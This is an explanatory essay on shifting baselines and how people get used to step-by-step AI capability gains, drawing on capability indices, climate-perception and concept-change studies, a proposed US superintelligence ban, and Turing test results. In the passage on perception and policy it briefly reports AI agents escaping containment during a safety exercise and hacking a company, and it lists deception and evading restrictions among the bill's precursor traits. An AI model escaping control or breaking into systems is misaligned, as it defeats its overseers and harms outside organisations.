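# Shifting baselines and the normalization of step-by-step gains in AI capability

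## What are shifting baselines, and what have they to do with limits on AI?

In March 2023 the US company OpenAI released GPT-4, then the most capable AI model available to the public. It answered typed questions with text. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) fits a formula that converts a model's test results into the length of task it can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. For GPT-4 the formula gives about four minutes. By late 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could operate a computer by itself. According to OpenAI, it fills in online forms, updates customer records, installs and tests software, and can build a website and check that its features work. It scored 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at roughly 40 minutes per task.

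GPT-6 Astra is a different kind of tool from GPT-4, but compared with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 65.7 percent on the same test, it is seven points better and a good deal faster. Both comparisons are correct, and which one people make depends on their baseline, the past state against which a person or an institution judges whether something is unusual. A shifting baseline moves with recent experience, so a large total change looks small at every moment along the way.

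Shifting baselines are easily confused with gradualism and normalization. Gradualism is progress in many small steps rather than a few large ones, so it describes the technology, whereas a shifting baseline describes the observer. Normalization is the process by which people come to treat something once remarkable or unacceptable as ordinary. It can include acceptance, which a shifted baseline does not require. Most people, for example, find spam email ordinary but still want it stopped.

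### Where the idea comes from

The idea of shifting baselines goes back to *Design With Nature* (1969), in which the landscape architect Ian McHarg compared the modern landscape with the one on which ancient peoples had lived. The fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly applied the idea to his own colleagues in a 1995 paper, "Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries". He argued that fisheries scientists tended to take the stocks they found at the start of their careers as the natural state. They therefore treated a stock that had been shrinking for centuries as healthy, and counted only the losses that came after they started work. If a stock shrinks by a fifth during each of five successive careers, about two-thirds of the fish disappear, though no scientist sees a fall of more than 20 percent.

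Jared Diamond called much the same process "creeping normality" in *Collapse* (2005). He wanted to explain how the people of Easter Island could have cut down their last tree, and suspected that the forest had vanished so slowly, over decades, that no single felling looked like a disaster.

Writers on the subject often use the figure of speech of a frog that stays in slowly heated water until the water boils. The story is not evidence about how frogs or people behave, and real frogs jump out when the water gets uncomfortable.

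The fisheries case differs from AI in two important ways. Pauly's baselines shifted largely because younger scientists, who had never seen the sea in its earlier state, replaced older ones. Nearly every adult who judges AI in 2026 was already an adult in 2023, so if baselines for AI have shifted, they have done so within people's own memories, over months. That would require a different mechanism and separate evidence. AI capability is also increasing, whereas fish stocks declined, although the writer Mark Henry has extended the concept to slow improvements that people fail to notice.

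Fisheries science also found a partial remedy. Most modern stock assessments include historical catches or estimate how depleted a stock already was when good data began. Old records have faults, and anecdotes about past abundance can mislead badly, but an institution that writes down its baseline does not have to rely on anyone's sense of what is normal. Individuals can also keep a fixed baseline. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a September 2026 release from the office of Senator Bernie Sanders, Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, compared the newest models with the first version of ChatGPT, from four years earlier, and skipped everything in between.

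### How far AI has moved, and in what size of step

Testing whether AI progress has been gradual requires a scale that covers the whole period. Single benchmarks (fixed sets of test problems) do not, because models tend to reach the top of one within one to three years, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Hard benchmarks also cannot show differences between early models. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, and its much weaker predecessor would both score zero on the advanced mathematics problems of FrontierMath.

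The Epoch Capabilities Index gets round this by merging many benchmarks into one scale. Ho and colleagues set out the method. They assume that each model has a capability *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a steepness *α*, and that these produce the score:

score = σ(*α*(*C* − *D*))

The symbol σ stands for an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 100 percent. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent. A computer then searches for the values of *C*, *D* and *α* that best reproduce the known results, 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared through other models that shared tests with both. Only differences on the scale are meaningful, so Ho and colleagues set the zero point at the difficulty of WinoGrande, an old benchmark. The published index uses the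 same approach with larger, more readable numbers.

The estimates by Ho and colleagues show how a shifting baseline would affect someone watching AI progress. Of the notable models they give a figure for, the table lists only those that beat every earlier one.

| Model | Released | Capability | Gain over previous best | Gain over GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 1.60 | | |
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | 1.67 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
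| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 1.77 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 1.81 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 2.16 | 0.35 | 0.56 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 2.28 | 0.12 | 0.68 |
| o3-mini | January 2025 | 2.29 | 0.01 | 0.69 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.51 | 0.22 | 0.91 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2.65 | 0.14 | 1.05 |

Someone who compares each model with the previous best sees the mostly small gains in the fourth column, while someone who keeps GPT-4 as the baseline sees the cumulative gains in the fifth. By the conversion formula, the total gain of 1.05 lengthens the tasks a model can complete about 48-fold, from four minutes to three hours, though no single step in the table lengthens them even fourfold. The steps are uneven, and a third of the total gain came with o1-mini, one of the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

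According to Epoch AI, progress on the index sped up by 90 percent in April 2024. In a September 2026 data insight, Epoch reported that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took the record in June 2026 with 161, one point above OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, according to ProPakistani. By November its successor, Claude Fable 5.2, had reached 174, above the previous high of 169 for GPT-6 Astra, according to *The Epoch Brief* of November 11, 2026. The record had risen 13 points in about five months, nearly as much as it had been rising in a year. On November 17, Epoch reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied the record.

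The leading model also changes more often. GPT-4 led the index for about a year, and Epoch AI found that no model since had led for much more than three months. The public had a long time in 2023 to get used to one best model, but now a new model is often overtaken before many people have tried it. A baseline that follows the frontier can therefore shift far more often.

Ho and colleagues concede that no single number can capture a model's capabilities. Their method underestimated Claude models on a coding benchmark and overestimated them on one that tests geography from images. Whether progress looks gradual also depends on the measure. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 scored below 10 percent in early 2026 and Fable 5 scored 88 percent a few months later, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*.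 The S-shaped curve accounts for some of this rise because, as Epoch AI explains, a small gain in capability produces a large gain in score in the curve's steep middle stretch. Over the same months, a research mathematician may have seen a dramatic improvement while an office worker noticed a slight one.

### What a fixed line on AI would be

A fixed line is a limit that people set in advance and intend to keep, however ordinary the technology below it becomes. It resembles a fishery's historical catch record because it lets officials compare today's technology with a standard written down earlier.

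The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Casar introduced in the US Congress in September 2026, would draw such a line. Congress has not passed it. The bill would permanently forbid anyone to build or deploy artificial superintelligence. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that a system qualifies if it beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or if it can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison.

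The first of these tests uses human performance as its baseline, which does not rise when a company releases a new model, so on paper the threshold stays fixed. It is also lower than the usual threshold for "superintelligence". Researchers mostly use the word for AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks, but the bill does not require so large a margin or so wide a range of tasks.

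The wording of the proposed ban had already changed once. Sanders and Casar's summary from early September, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed to ban systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Press accounts of the bill itself, such as Cappelletti (2026), *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, describe only systems that exceed human performance. No one knows how much time would pass between a model that matches people and one that exceeds them.

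Because superintelligence may be hard to recognize before it exists, the bill also sets a lower threshold. It prohibits any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning any of six listed traits that could lead to superintelligence. The first is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development. Another is the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) names three more: helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions.

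AI may already have crossed this lower line. Del Schlangen makes this objection in *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an opinion piece in the libertarian magazine Reason. The bill's sponsors had said in a press release that current models can hack into computers and automate research to build smarter AI. Schlangen argues that, by this description, the bill would outlaw systems that leading companies are developing today. The objection is fair, and it changes the problem, because a ban on traits of existing models would take away tools people are used to instead of only preventing new ones from being built.

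The bill also sets a numerical threshold. It would pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more arithmetic operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has its staff and has issued clear rules. A number's meaning cannot drift as a word's can, but the level of capability this threshold corresponds to can still change, because better training methods let developers get more capability out of the same amount of computing. A model just under the threshold in 2028 may outperform one well over it in 2026.

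The meanings of words drift more easily. Roll Call reported that, the week the bill was introduced, President Donald Trump said he would call AI "superintelligence" because "artificial" makes it sound fake. If that usage caught on, a ban on superintelligence would sound to many voters like a ban on products they already have. The AI effect could cause the opposite problem. People stop counting a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it, so they might never agree that a system was superintelligent.

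### Four links from perception to policy

The worry is that gradual progress could cause a limit on AI to fail without anyone deciding to abandon it. According to this argument, people's sense of normal resets as models improve, so AI comes to seem ordinary and concern about it falls. Fewer people would then support a limit, so legislators might never pass it, or officials might loosen it, stop enforcing it or repeal it.

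Any of the four links can fail while the others hold, and the whole chain may be unlikely even if each link is likely. If each link had an 80 percent chance of holding, given the ones before it, all four would hold only about 41 percent of the time. The 80 percent is an illustration, and nobody has measured the real figure. Each link also rests on a different kind of evidence.

Getting used to something makes it less surprising, but concern depends on how much harm people expect. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), Sanders' announcement of the ban cited an incident in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the company Hugging Face. A person who works with AI agents every day and finds them dull could be more alarmed by that news than someone who has never used one. A survey showing that new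 models no longer amaze people therefore doesn't show whether they worry less.

People can also be concerned about AI without supporting a particular limit on it. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but declined to endorse their ban, preferring a "more measured approach". Casar says others resist a mandatory pause at home unless other countries agree to one. Salience, or how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues, is also relevant. A voter can tell a pollster that AI is frightening but choose a candidate based on food prices.

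Public support is a poor guide to whether a limit stands. Repealing a law takes votes and effort, so a law can outlast the alarm that produced it. A popular proposal can also fail, and Cappelletti thinks the Sanders bill is unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that has struggled to agree on much milder rules. A limit can even loosen without any change in public opinion. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because of the use of AI in research. Regulators and courts would decide whether that amounts to "greatly" accelerating AI research, in the bill's phrase, and they could decide either way without consulting the public.

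The collapse of a limit on AI is also not, by itself, evidence that people had come to see AI as ordinary. Trump, for example, regards the technology as extraordinary and argues against limits. He told the United Nations General Assembly in September 2026 that whoever wins superintelligence wins, and opposed what he called a "globalist scheme" to control AI.

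## How fast do people get used to gradual change?

Researchers who study shifting baselines distinguish two kinds of forgetting. In generational amnesia, older people remember how things used to be but do not pass the memory on, so younger people take what they grew up with as normal. In personal amnesia, people who lived through a change forget it and come to believe that things have always been much as they are now.

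A small survey in Cherry Burton, a village in Yorkshire, found signs that people can miss gradual change because they never learned what came before or because they misremember it. According to Imperial College London's *Village bird study highlights loss of wildlife knowledge* (2009), researchers asked 50 residents to name the three most common birds in the village in 2006 and the three most common 20 years earlier. Young and old did equally well on the recent birds, but older residents did better on the earlier ones, which would fit with nobody having told the young about them. Residents who thought nothing had changed tended to name today's common birds for the earlier date, which suggests that some of them remembered the past as being like the present.

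### Differences between old and young

Most of the research concerns generational amnesia. *Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome* (Soga and Gaston, 2024) reviewed 73 studies from 30 countries. Each study compared people of different ages, or with different lengths of experience, by what state of the environment they considered normal or how much change they had noticed. A few studies asked about two things, such as rainfall and fish, so there were 77 measures. Thirteen produced mixed or unclear results. In 55 of the remaining 64, or 86 percent, older people held the higher baseline, meaning they remembered a richer or healthier environment or noticed more of the decline. If age made no difference, about half would have shown this pattern. It was strongest for the depletion of natural resources, mostly fish (22 of 23 measures), and weaker for climate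 (24 of 31).

Soga and Gaston could not combine the studies into one estimate of the age difference because the methods varied too much. Instead, they counted how many results went in each direction, ignoring their size and statistical significance. A small survey that found a slight difference therefore counts as much as a large survey that found a huge one. In one Alaskan study, the share of people who saw the water supply getting worse was over 70 percent smaller among younger generations than among older ones, while some studies elsewhere found almost no difference.

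The studies were also of moderate quality, averaging 2.0 out of 5 on a standard rating scale. About 80 percent of the measures came from farmers, fishers and others whose living depends on natural resources, and it is unclear how well they represent the general public. Fisheries researchers who found no age difference may never have published their results. Some older people may also remember a better past than the one they had, which psychologists call a memory illusion. Soga and Gaston doubt that this explains much, because the environment really was deteriorating in almost all the places studied.

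The review's biggest limitation for AI is that every study in it surveyed people at a single time. Such surveys can show that a 70-year-old and a 20-year-old have different baselines, but not whether either person's baseline has changed. The review is therefore good evidence that generations differ, but almost no evidence of how fast one person adjusts. It also provides little evidence about improvement. Younger people held the higher baseline in only nine measures, and Soga and Gaston caution that researchers may not have looked for baselines that rise.

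A place that declined and then recovered offers a better comparison with AI. In the river at Harbin, in northeastern China, the number of fish species fell from 79 in the 1970s to 34 in 2000, and restoration raised it to 64 by 2020. *Addressing environmental misperceptions for nature recovery* (Gao, zu Ermgassen and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,018 people's survey answers about the fish, water quality and green space in one district with official records. Most respondents got the direction of change right. But some who had been there during the decline reported only improvement, which the paper classifies as personal amnesia.

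People who had known the district longer knew more about how it had changed, but age made no significant difference. This matters for AI because even a 60-year-old can be new to it. Someone who first tries a chatbot in 2026 will not have used GPT-4 and will probably take the 2026 product as normal, much as a young fisheries scientist takes the current fish stocks as normal. Generational amnesia could therefore affect how people see AI after all, with "generations" of users only a year or two apart.

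Some people who seem to have forgotten an earlier state may never have noticed it. In Harbin, 32 percent of respondents said they had paid little attention to nature during their visits, while 16 percent said they had known something about the local environment but could no longer remember it. Old photographs or records may help people who have forgotten, but those who never noticed the earlier state would first have to take an interest in it.

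### People stopped talking about the weather but still disliked it

The most direct estimate of how fast a baseline moves comes from a study of Twitter posts about the weather. In *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019) collected all 2.18 billion posts that carried a location in the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016, written by 12.8 million users. They used a list of weather words to find the posts about weather, then counted those posts in each county each week to measure how remarkable people found the temperature.

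Temperatures in the United States have changed unevenly. A county might have become much warmer in March since the 1980s but hardly at all in November, while its neighbor showed the opposite pattern. Moore and colleagues used these differences to test whether people posted less on Twitter about an unusual temperature if their county had already had several years like it. They compared each week's temperature with the county's average for the same week in 1981–1990, and accounted for rain, humidity, cloud and the number of Twitter users.

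In the coldest quarter of the data, a week 3°C below the old average drew extra posts about the weather at first, but none after more than five years of such cold. In hot and humid conditions, posting about unusual heat faded even faster, though that estimate is less precise. From the pattern in the cold weeks, Moore and colleagues calculated that people's sense of normal weather came from the weather two to eight years earlier, with years two to four counting most. The study followed counties, not individuals, but few counties replace their population in five years, so most of the adjustment must have happened within people's own memories.

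People might have stopped remarking on the cold because they had adapted to it, with warmer coats or better heating. Or they might have been as uncomfortable as ever and merely stopped being surprised. To find out which, Moore and colleagues used two standard word-scoring methods to measure how positive or negative the tone was in posts that did not mention the weather. Extreme temperatures made the tone more negative, even after five to ten years of exposure, long after people had stopped remarking on them.

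These findings support the first link in the argument about AI, but not clearly the second. People's sense of normal reset within a few years, yet the temperatures they had got used to still made them unhappy. The comparison is imperfect, because a bad mood in a cold week is not the same as concern about climate change. Still, it shows that surprise can fade while distress remains, so polls that measure worry directly are a better guide to public concern about AI than the amount of excited talk about new models.

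When people stop talking about a change, their silence can still affect policy. Moore and colleagues cite research showing that policy tends to advance during "windows of opportunity", when the public is focused on a problem. If people stop remarking on a change within a few years, those windows may be short even though people haven't come to like the change. A preliminary analysis in the same study found that belief in climate change across US counties was related to how unusual recent temperatures were relative to the shifting baseline, even after accounting for how much each county had warmed since the 1980s. Recent experience may therefore affect what people believe as well as what they talk about.

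The study covered only average temperatures. Moore and colleagues think that storms, droughts, wildfires and floods may be harder to get used to, because they do more damage and attract more attention. In AI, a slightly better model every few weeks resembles a slow rise in temperature, whereas an agent that breaks into a company's computers is more like a flood. Evidence that people get used to better models would not show that they also get used to break-ins.

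### Making a gradual trend visible

How people see a trend depends partly on how it is presented. In Princeton, New Jersey, a lake that residents had skated on for generations stopped freezing over. The town had suffered no dramatic floods or fires, but the loss of skating gave residents a recognizable sign of warming. The case helped inspire the series of experiments in *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (Liu et al., 2025).

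The experiments, with 799 participants, compared charts of continuous data, such as average temperature, with charts of yes/no data, such as whether a lake froze each winter. *Informing the Boiling Frog*, the team's own account, describes one experiment in which each participant saw one of the two charts for a fictional town and then rated how much climate change had affected it. Although the researchers matched the strength of the trends in the two charts, people who saw the lake chart thought climate change had affected the town more. They even thought the temperature had changed more, although they had not seen a temperature chart. Data from real lakes gave similar results.

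The two groups' average ratings differed by 0.40 standard deviations (*d* = 0.40, 95 percent confidence interval 0.26 to 0.54). A standard deviation measures how widely individual ratings spread. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random person from the lake group would give a higher rating than a random person from the temperature group about 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the charts made no difference. The effect is real but modest, and many people who saw the temperature chart still perceived a large impact.

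Follow-up experiments with 398 people suggested an explanation. Participants who saw yes/no data were more likely to report a sudden shift, and they agreed more closely on the year of the shift, even though the underlying trend contained no jump. A lake that freezes most winters, then some winters, then hardly ever seems to have switched from one state to another, although the probability of freezing fell steadily. Emotional attachment to skating, or the ease of reading a yes/no chart, could also have contributed.

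These results suggest that people might notice AI progress more if they saw it as a series of thresholds crossed. The estimated task lengths for successive models, from GPT-4 to GPT-5, form a rising curve, but they could also be reported as a yes or no answer to whether the best model can complete a task that takes a person an hour. In the previous section's table, the estimates give a no for every model before o3, in April 2025, and a yes from o3 onward. "Models can now do an hour's work" is probably easier to grasp than a gain of 0.22 on a capability scale.

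A lake can freeze again after a mild winter, however, while an AI threshold usually stays crossed. The chart for AI would therefore show one clean jump, and whoever draws it decides where the jump falls. Setting the threshold at two and a half hours, for example, moves the jump from o3 to GPT-5, four months later. Someone could choose a threshold that models have just crossed to alarm the public, or one that is still far off to calm it. Thresholds chosen in advance would be harder to manipulate.

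A ban on superintelligence sets such a threshold in advance, but on its own it would do little to make progress visible. The answer to "has anyone built superintelligence yet?" could be no every year until it is suddenly yes. Showing that superintelligence was getting closer would require several lower thresholds, such as the six "precursor" traits in the Sanders bill, and officials would have to agree on when a model had each trait.

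The benefit might not last, either. The researchers measured how people perceived the charts and left the question of whether the effect leads to action for future work. Soga and Gaston note that giving people information about past environments often has only a limited and short-lived effect. A crossed threshold can become part of the next baseline, so a government that relied on this method would have to keep reminding people where things had started.

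### A simple model of a baseline that lags behind

A little algebra shows how a shifting baseline would affect someone who watches AI improve. Suppose that capability now stands at *C* and has been rising steadily by *g* points a year. Then *k* years ago it stood at *C* − *gk*. Suppose also that a person's baseline *B* is a weighted average of past levels, where *w*ₖ is the weight on the level *k* years ago and the weights add up to 1:

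*B* = Σ *w*ₖ(*C* − *gk*) = *C* − *gL*

Here *L* stands for Σ *w*ₖ*k*, the mean lag, or how many years out of date the baseline is on average. The perceived gap between the present and normal is therefore

*C* − *B* = *gL*

The perceived gap does not depend on the level *C*. However capable AI becomes, the person perceives the same gap every year, as long as the speed of progress and the lag stay the same. In this model, people keep noticing progress but fail to notice that it adds up.

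On the Epoch Capabilities Index, *g* has lately been about 14 points a year. For comparison, Epoch AI's scores for o1-mini and o3, released seven months apart, differ by about 10 points. Nobody has measured *L* for AI, so the calculations below are only illustrative. A lag of one year would suit someone who follows AI closely. A lag of four years is closer to the weather study. Equal weights on the weather of two to eight years ago would give a mean lag of five years, and the extra weight on years two to four lowers that mean somewhat.

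| Yearly gain | Gap with a 1-year lag | Gap with a 4-year lag | Gap from a fixed baseline after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 points | 14 | 56 | 140 |
| 28 points | 28 | 112 | 280 |
| 14 points, split over ten releases | 13.3 to 14.7 | 55.3 to 56.7 | 140 |

After ten years, a person whose baseline lags by one year still sees a gap of 14 points, while a person who never moved the baseline sees 140. AI seems more remarkable to people with longer lags, and a four-year lag produces four times as much perceived change as a one-year lag. If the model is right, the people who update fastest, including many who work in AI, could be the least impressed.

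Doubling the speed of progress eventually doubles the gap between current AI capability and a person's baseline. Suppose someone's baseline gives equal weight to every moment of the past two years, for a mean lag of one year. If progress jumps from 14 to 28 points a year, the gap grows from 14 points to 24.5 after one year and to 28 after two. It then stays at 28, and the person is used to the faster pace. Something like this may already have happened after progress sped up in April 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the pace rose from about 8 points a year to about 15, so with a one-year lag the perceived gap would have grown from about 8 points to about 15.

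If progress stopped, the same person's gap would shrink to zero within two years. This is awkward for anyone who wants to pause AI, because a successful pause would give everyone time to get used to existing technology. That technology might then seem less in need of restriction, even though its capabilities and dangers had not changed.

Splitting the same yearly gain into smaller releases removes the moments of greatest surprise but does not reduce the average amount of change that a person perceives. If ten releases a year each add 1.4 points, the gap for the person with the two-year memory ranges from 13.3 points just before a release to 14.7 just after one. With a single yearly release of 14 points, it ranges from 7 to 21. The average gap is 14 points in both cases.

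That changes if people measure their baseline in releases instead of years. In the model, someone who compares each release only with the one before it sees a gain of 14 points when there is one release a year but 1.4 points when there are ten, because the comparison then goes back about five weeks instead of a year. To such a person, Claude Fable 5's one-point improvement on the record in June 2026 would have looked tiny. Whether small steps make progress look small therefore depends on whether people compare with an earlier date or an earlier release, and no one has tested which they do for AI.

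The result also depends on the scale. The gap stays constant in index points because the index has risen in roughly a straight line, but task length grows exponentially. If it doubled every six months, the best model would always handle tasks four times as long as a year earlier, but the difference would grow from three minutes (four minutes compared with one) to three hours (four hours compared with one). A person who thinks in hours would find each year's gain more remarkable than the last, even if their baseline stayed exactly one year old.

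### Why the weather result may not transfer to AI

Moore and colleagues also applied their estimated baseline to 40 climate simulations of the 21st century under high emissions. The warming in the United States was very large relative to 1981–2010 but only slightly above zero relative to the shifting baseline, and in 26 percent of years the weather would have seemed cooler than normal. Year-to-year warming is small compared with the natural variation between years, so a person with a short memory could easily miss it.

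AI progress is much faster relative to its noise. The 26 percent figure allows a rough comparison. If the yearly deviations from the shifting baseline follow a bell curve, having 26 percent of them below zero implies an average gap of about 0.64 standard deviations. For AI, even a one-year lag gives a gap of 14 points. Epoch AI's 90 percent uncertainty range for o1-mini, which is fairly wide, is 133.0 to 138.0. This corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, so the gap is about nine standard deviations. The best score achieved so far also cannot fall, so AI has no equivalent of a cold year that makes people doubt the trend.

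The comparison is only approximate, because one kind of noise is natural variation that people feel and the other is uncertainty in measurement. It still shows that the most worrying part of the climate result, that people cannot see the change at all, does not automatically apply to AI. A person with a short memory would not realize how far AI had come since 2023 but could still see that it was better than last year.

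The size of *g* also differs from person to person. Someone who uses AI only to tidy up emails may have found the models of 2024 good enough, so their *g* has been close to zero, whatever the index shows. Ordinary use is also noisy, because a model that does well one day may make a silly mistake the next. For this person, AI progress could be about as hard to perceive as warming. A mathematician or programmer, whose hardest problems the models have only recently begun to solve, would perceive a much larger gap with the same memory.

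### When judgment shifts toward alarm

People's standards can move because they get used to something, but also because their concept of it widens as examples become rare. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed students 1,000 colored dots, one at a time, and asked whether each was blue. The dots ranged from very purple to very blue. For some participants, the share of dots from the blue half of the range fell from 50 percent to 6 percent, and they began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue.

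The effect persisted even when the researchers told participants that blue dots would become less common, and when they told participants to be consistent and offered $10 to the five who did best. It also appeared in more serious judgments. When threatening faces became rare, participants began to see more neutral faces as threatening, and when unethical research proposals became rare, they rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

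For AI, this means that concern may not fall as problems become less common. If serious accidents became rare, people might treat milder failures as serious. A regulator whose staff had dealt with most of the dangerous cases could become stricter about the rest without changing any written rule. People who worry about normalization usually assume that standards can only loosen, but in these cases they would tighten.

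People's concepts can also narrow when examples become more common. In another of the experiments, blue dots rose from 6 to 50 percent of those shown, and participants' concept of blue narrowed. AI may be closer to this case, because impressive feats are becoming more common and people may reserve the word "impressive" for fewer of them. Whether people become easier or harder to alarm would depend on whether frightening incidents become rarer or more common. Better safeguards could make them rarer, while wider use of more capable models could make them more common.

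Levari and colleagues also tested whether it matters that the change is gradual. In one group the share of blue dots fell in stages, and in another it dropped from 50 to 6 percent all at once. Participants' concept of blue widened in both groups, with no significant difference between them. If that held for AI, a few large jumps would shift people's standards as much as many small steps, and slow progress would carry no special danger. But the experiment is weak evidence for such a broad conclusion, because it had 37 participants, all Harvard students, who had no reason to care about the dots.

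Later research has found limits to the effect. Albrecht and Spektor (2025), in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, point to studies in which it appeared when people judged women's body size but not men's, which suggests that existing beliefs can block it. One explanation of the effect is that people judge each item by its place among those they have recently seen, including the most extreme ones. Consistent with this, Levari found in 2022 that the effect shrinks or disappears if the rare category also comes to include more extreme examples. The same could easily happen with AI incidents, since one spectacular accident might make moderate failures look mild by comparison, even in a year with few accidents overall.

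Feedback also affects how people respond when something becomes rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), a review of this research, describes experiments in which people's concepts widened only when no one told them whether their answers were right. When people did get feedback, they became more reluctant to report the rare thing. In studies of tasks like baggage screening, the share of targets that people miss can rise from about 10 percent to 30 or 40 percent as targets become rare. In a test of spotting road hazards, however, withholding feedback removed the bias toward missing hazards but did not clearly produce the opposite bias.

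This difference could separate the public from people who monitor AI for a living. A voter who worries about superintelligence gets no feedback on whether the worry is justified, and might come to see danger in more and more things. A safety engineer who investigates hundreds of alerts gets feedback every day, and finds that nearly all of them were harmless. The engineer knows more about ordinary cases but may also be more likely to dismiss a rare real alert.

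## Why does a task stop counting as intelligence once machines can do it?

The students who sorted colored dots changed what they meant by "blue" as blue dots became rarer or more common. AI researchers have long complained about the AI effect, in which people narrow the meaning of "intelligence" in a similar way each time a machine masters a new task.

The historian Pamela McCorduck, in *Machines Who Think*, called it an "odd paradox" that other fields take over the AI programs that work, leaving AI researchers with the unsolved problems. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Douglas Hofstadter credited the computer scientist Larry Tesler with a shorter version, "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet". The roboticist Rodney Brooks observed in 2002 that people tend to call a system "just computation" once they understand how it works.

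Brooks was describing what happens when someone explains a task, though writers often quote his remark as if it meant the same as the others. Before any machine played chess well, nobody could write down exactly how a master chose a move, so the skill seemed to require insight. A program is a written procedure, and each of its steps looks trivial.

McCorduck's paradox is more about labels, which can change without anyone changing their mind about intelligence. Reading printed text and recognizing speech were once core problems of AI. When programs could do both reliably, companies built these abilities into ordinary software and people stopped calling them AI.

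Pride may be another reason. The computer scientist Michael Kearns has suggested that people want to preserve a special role for humans. The same desire may affect how people compare themselves with animals. Popular Science's *ChatGPT passed the Turing Test. Now what?* lists tool use, building societies and empathy among the traits that people once thought only humans had.

If people stopped counting a task as intelligence mainly because they could explain how a machine does it, the effect should be weaker for language models. Developers train these models on text instead of writing out their steps, and even experts struggle to say how a model arrives at an answer. But many people still dismiss them as programs that merely predict the next word. Either a very incomplete explanation is enough to remove the mystery, or people have another motive, such as pride.

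Successful AI used to lose that label once it became part of other software, but this has partly reversed. During the "AI winters", when the field had a bad reputation, some researchers avoided the term "artificial intelligence". Companies now use it freely in marketing, and people may come to see AI as ordinary because they meet the label everywhere.

### Chess after Deep Blue

Researchers first regarded any program that could play checkers or chess as a demonstration of machine intelligence. The standard later rose to beating people. In *Sakana, Strawberry, and Scary AI* (Astral Codex Ten, 2024), the blogger Scott Alexander recalls that scientists in the 1970s sometimes said they would know a machine was truly intelligent if it could beat humans at chess. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, critics replied that it had won by brute force, working through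 vast numbers of possible moves and replies to choose the most promising line. This did not look like thinking, so chess stopped being a test of intelligence.

The critics had a reason to stop counting chess as a sign of intelligence. A person who plays chess well can also hold a conversation, read a map and learn to cook, so skill at chess seemed to indicate a broader ability. Deep Blue's victory showed that a machine could play chess well and do nothing else, which nobody could have learned from human players.

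The timing of an objection helps show whether a critic has moved the goalposts. That charge is more plausible against someone who accepted chess as a test until Deep Blue passed it, and only then found fault with the method, than against someone who said in 1975 that a fast enough search might win without any understanding. The earlier critic was criticizing the test itself. But a late objection can still be correct, because people sometimes discover a test's flaw only when something unexpected passes it.

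### The Turing test after 2025

Alan Turing proposed a broader test in 1950. He thought the question "Can machines think?" was too vague and replaced it with a game in which a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and has to say which is which. Turing argued that people cannot see into each other's minds, so they credit one another with intelligence because of how they behave. He concluded that people should be prepared to do the same for a machine whose behavior is indistinguishable from a person's.

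Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran the game as a preregistered randomized experiment. Each judge chatted with a person and an AI system at the same time for five minutes, then decided which was human. Dolan (2026), in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*, reports that the participants were 126 students at the University of California San Diego, then 158 people from an online survey platform. Some models received only a brief instruction that they were in a Turing test. Others also received a "persona" prompt to act like an introverted young person who knew internet culture and slang. In a later replication with 205 new participants, the chats lasted 15 minutes.

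| System | Instructions | Length of chat | How often judges chose it as the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Persona | 5 minutes | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Persona | 5 minutes | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | No persona | 5 minutes | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | No persona | 5 minutes | 36% |
| ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot | Fixed rules | 5 minutes | 23% |
| GPT-4o | No persona | 5 minutes | 21% |
| GPT-5 | Persona | 15 minutes | 59% |
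| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Persona | 15 minutes | 56% |
| ELIZA | Fixed rules | 15 minutes | 17% |

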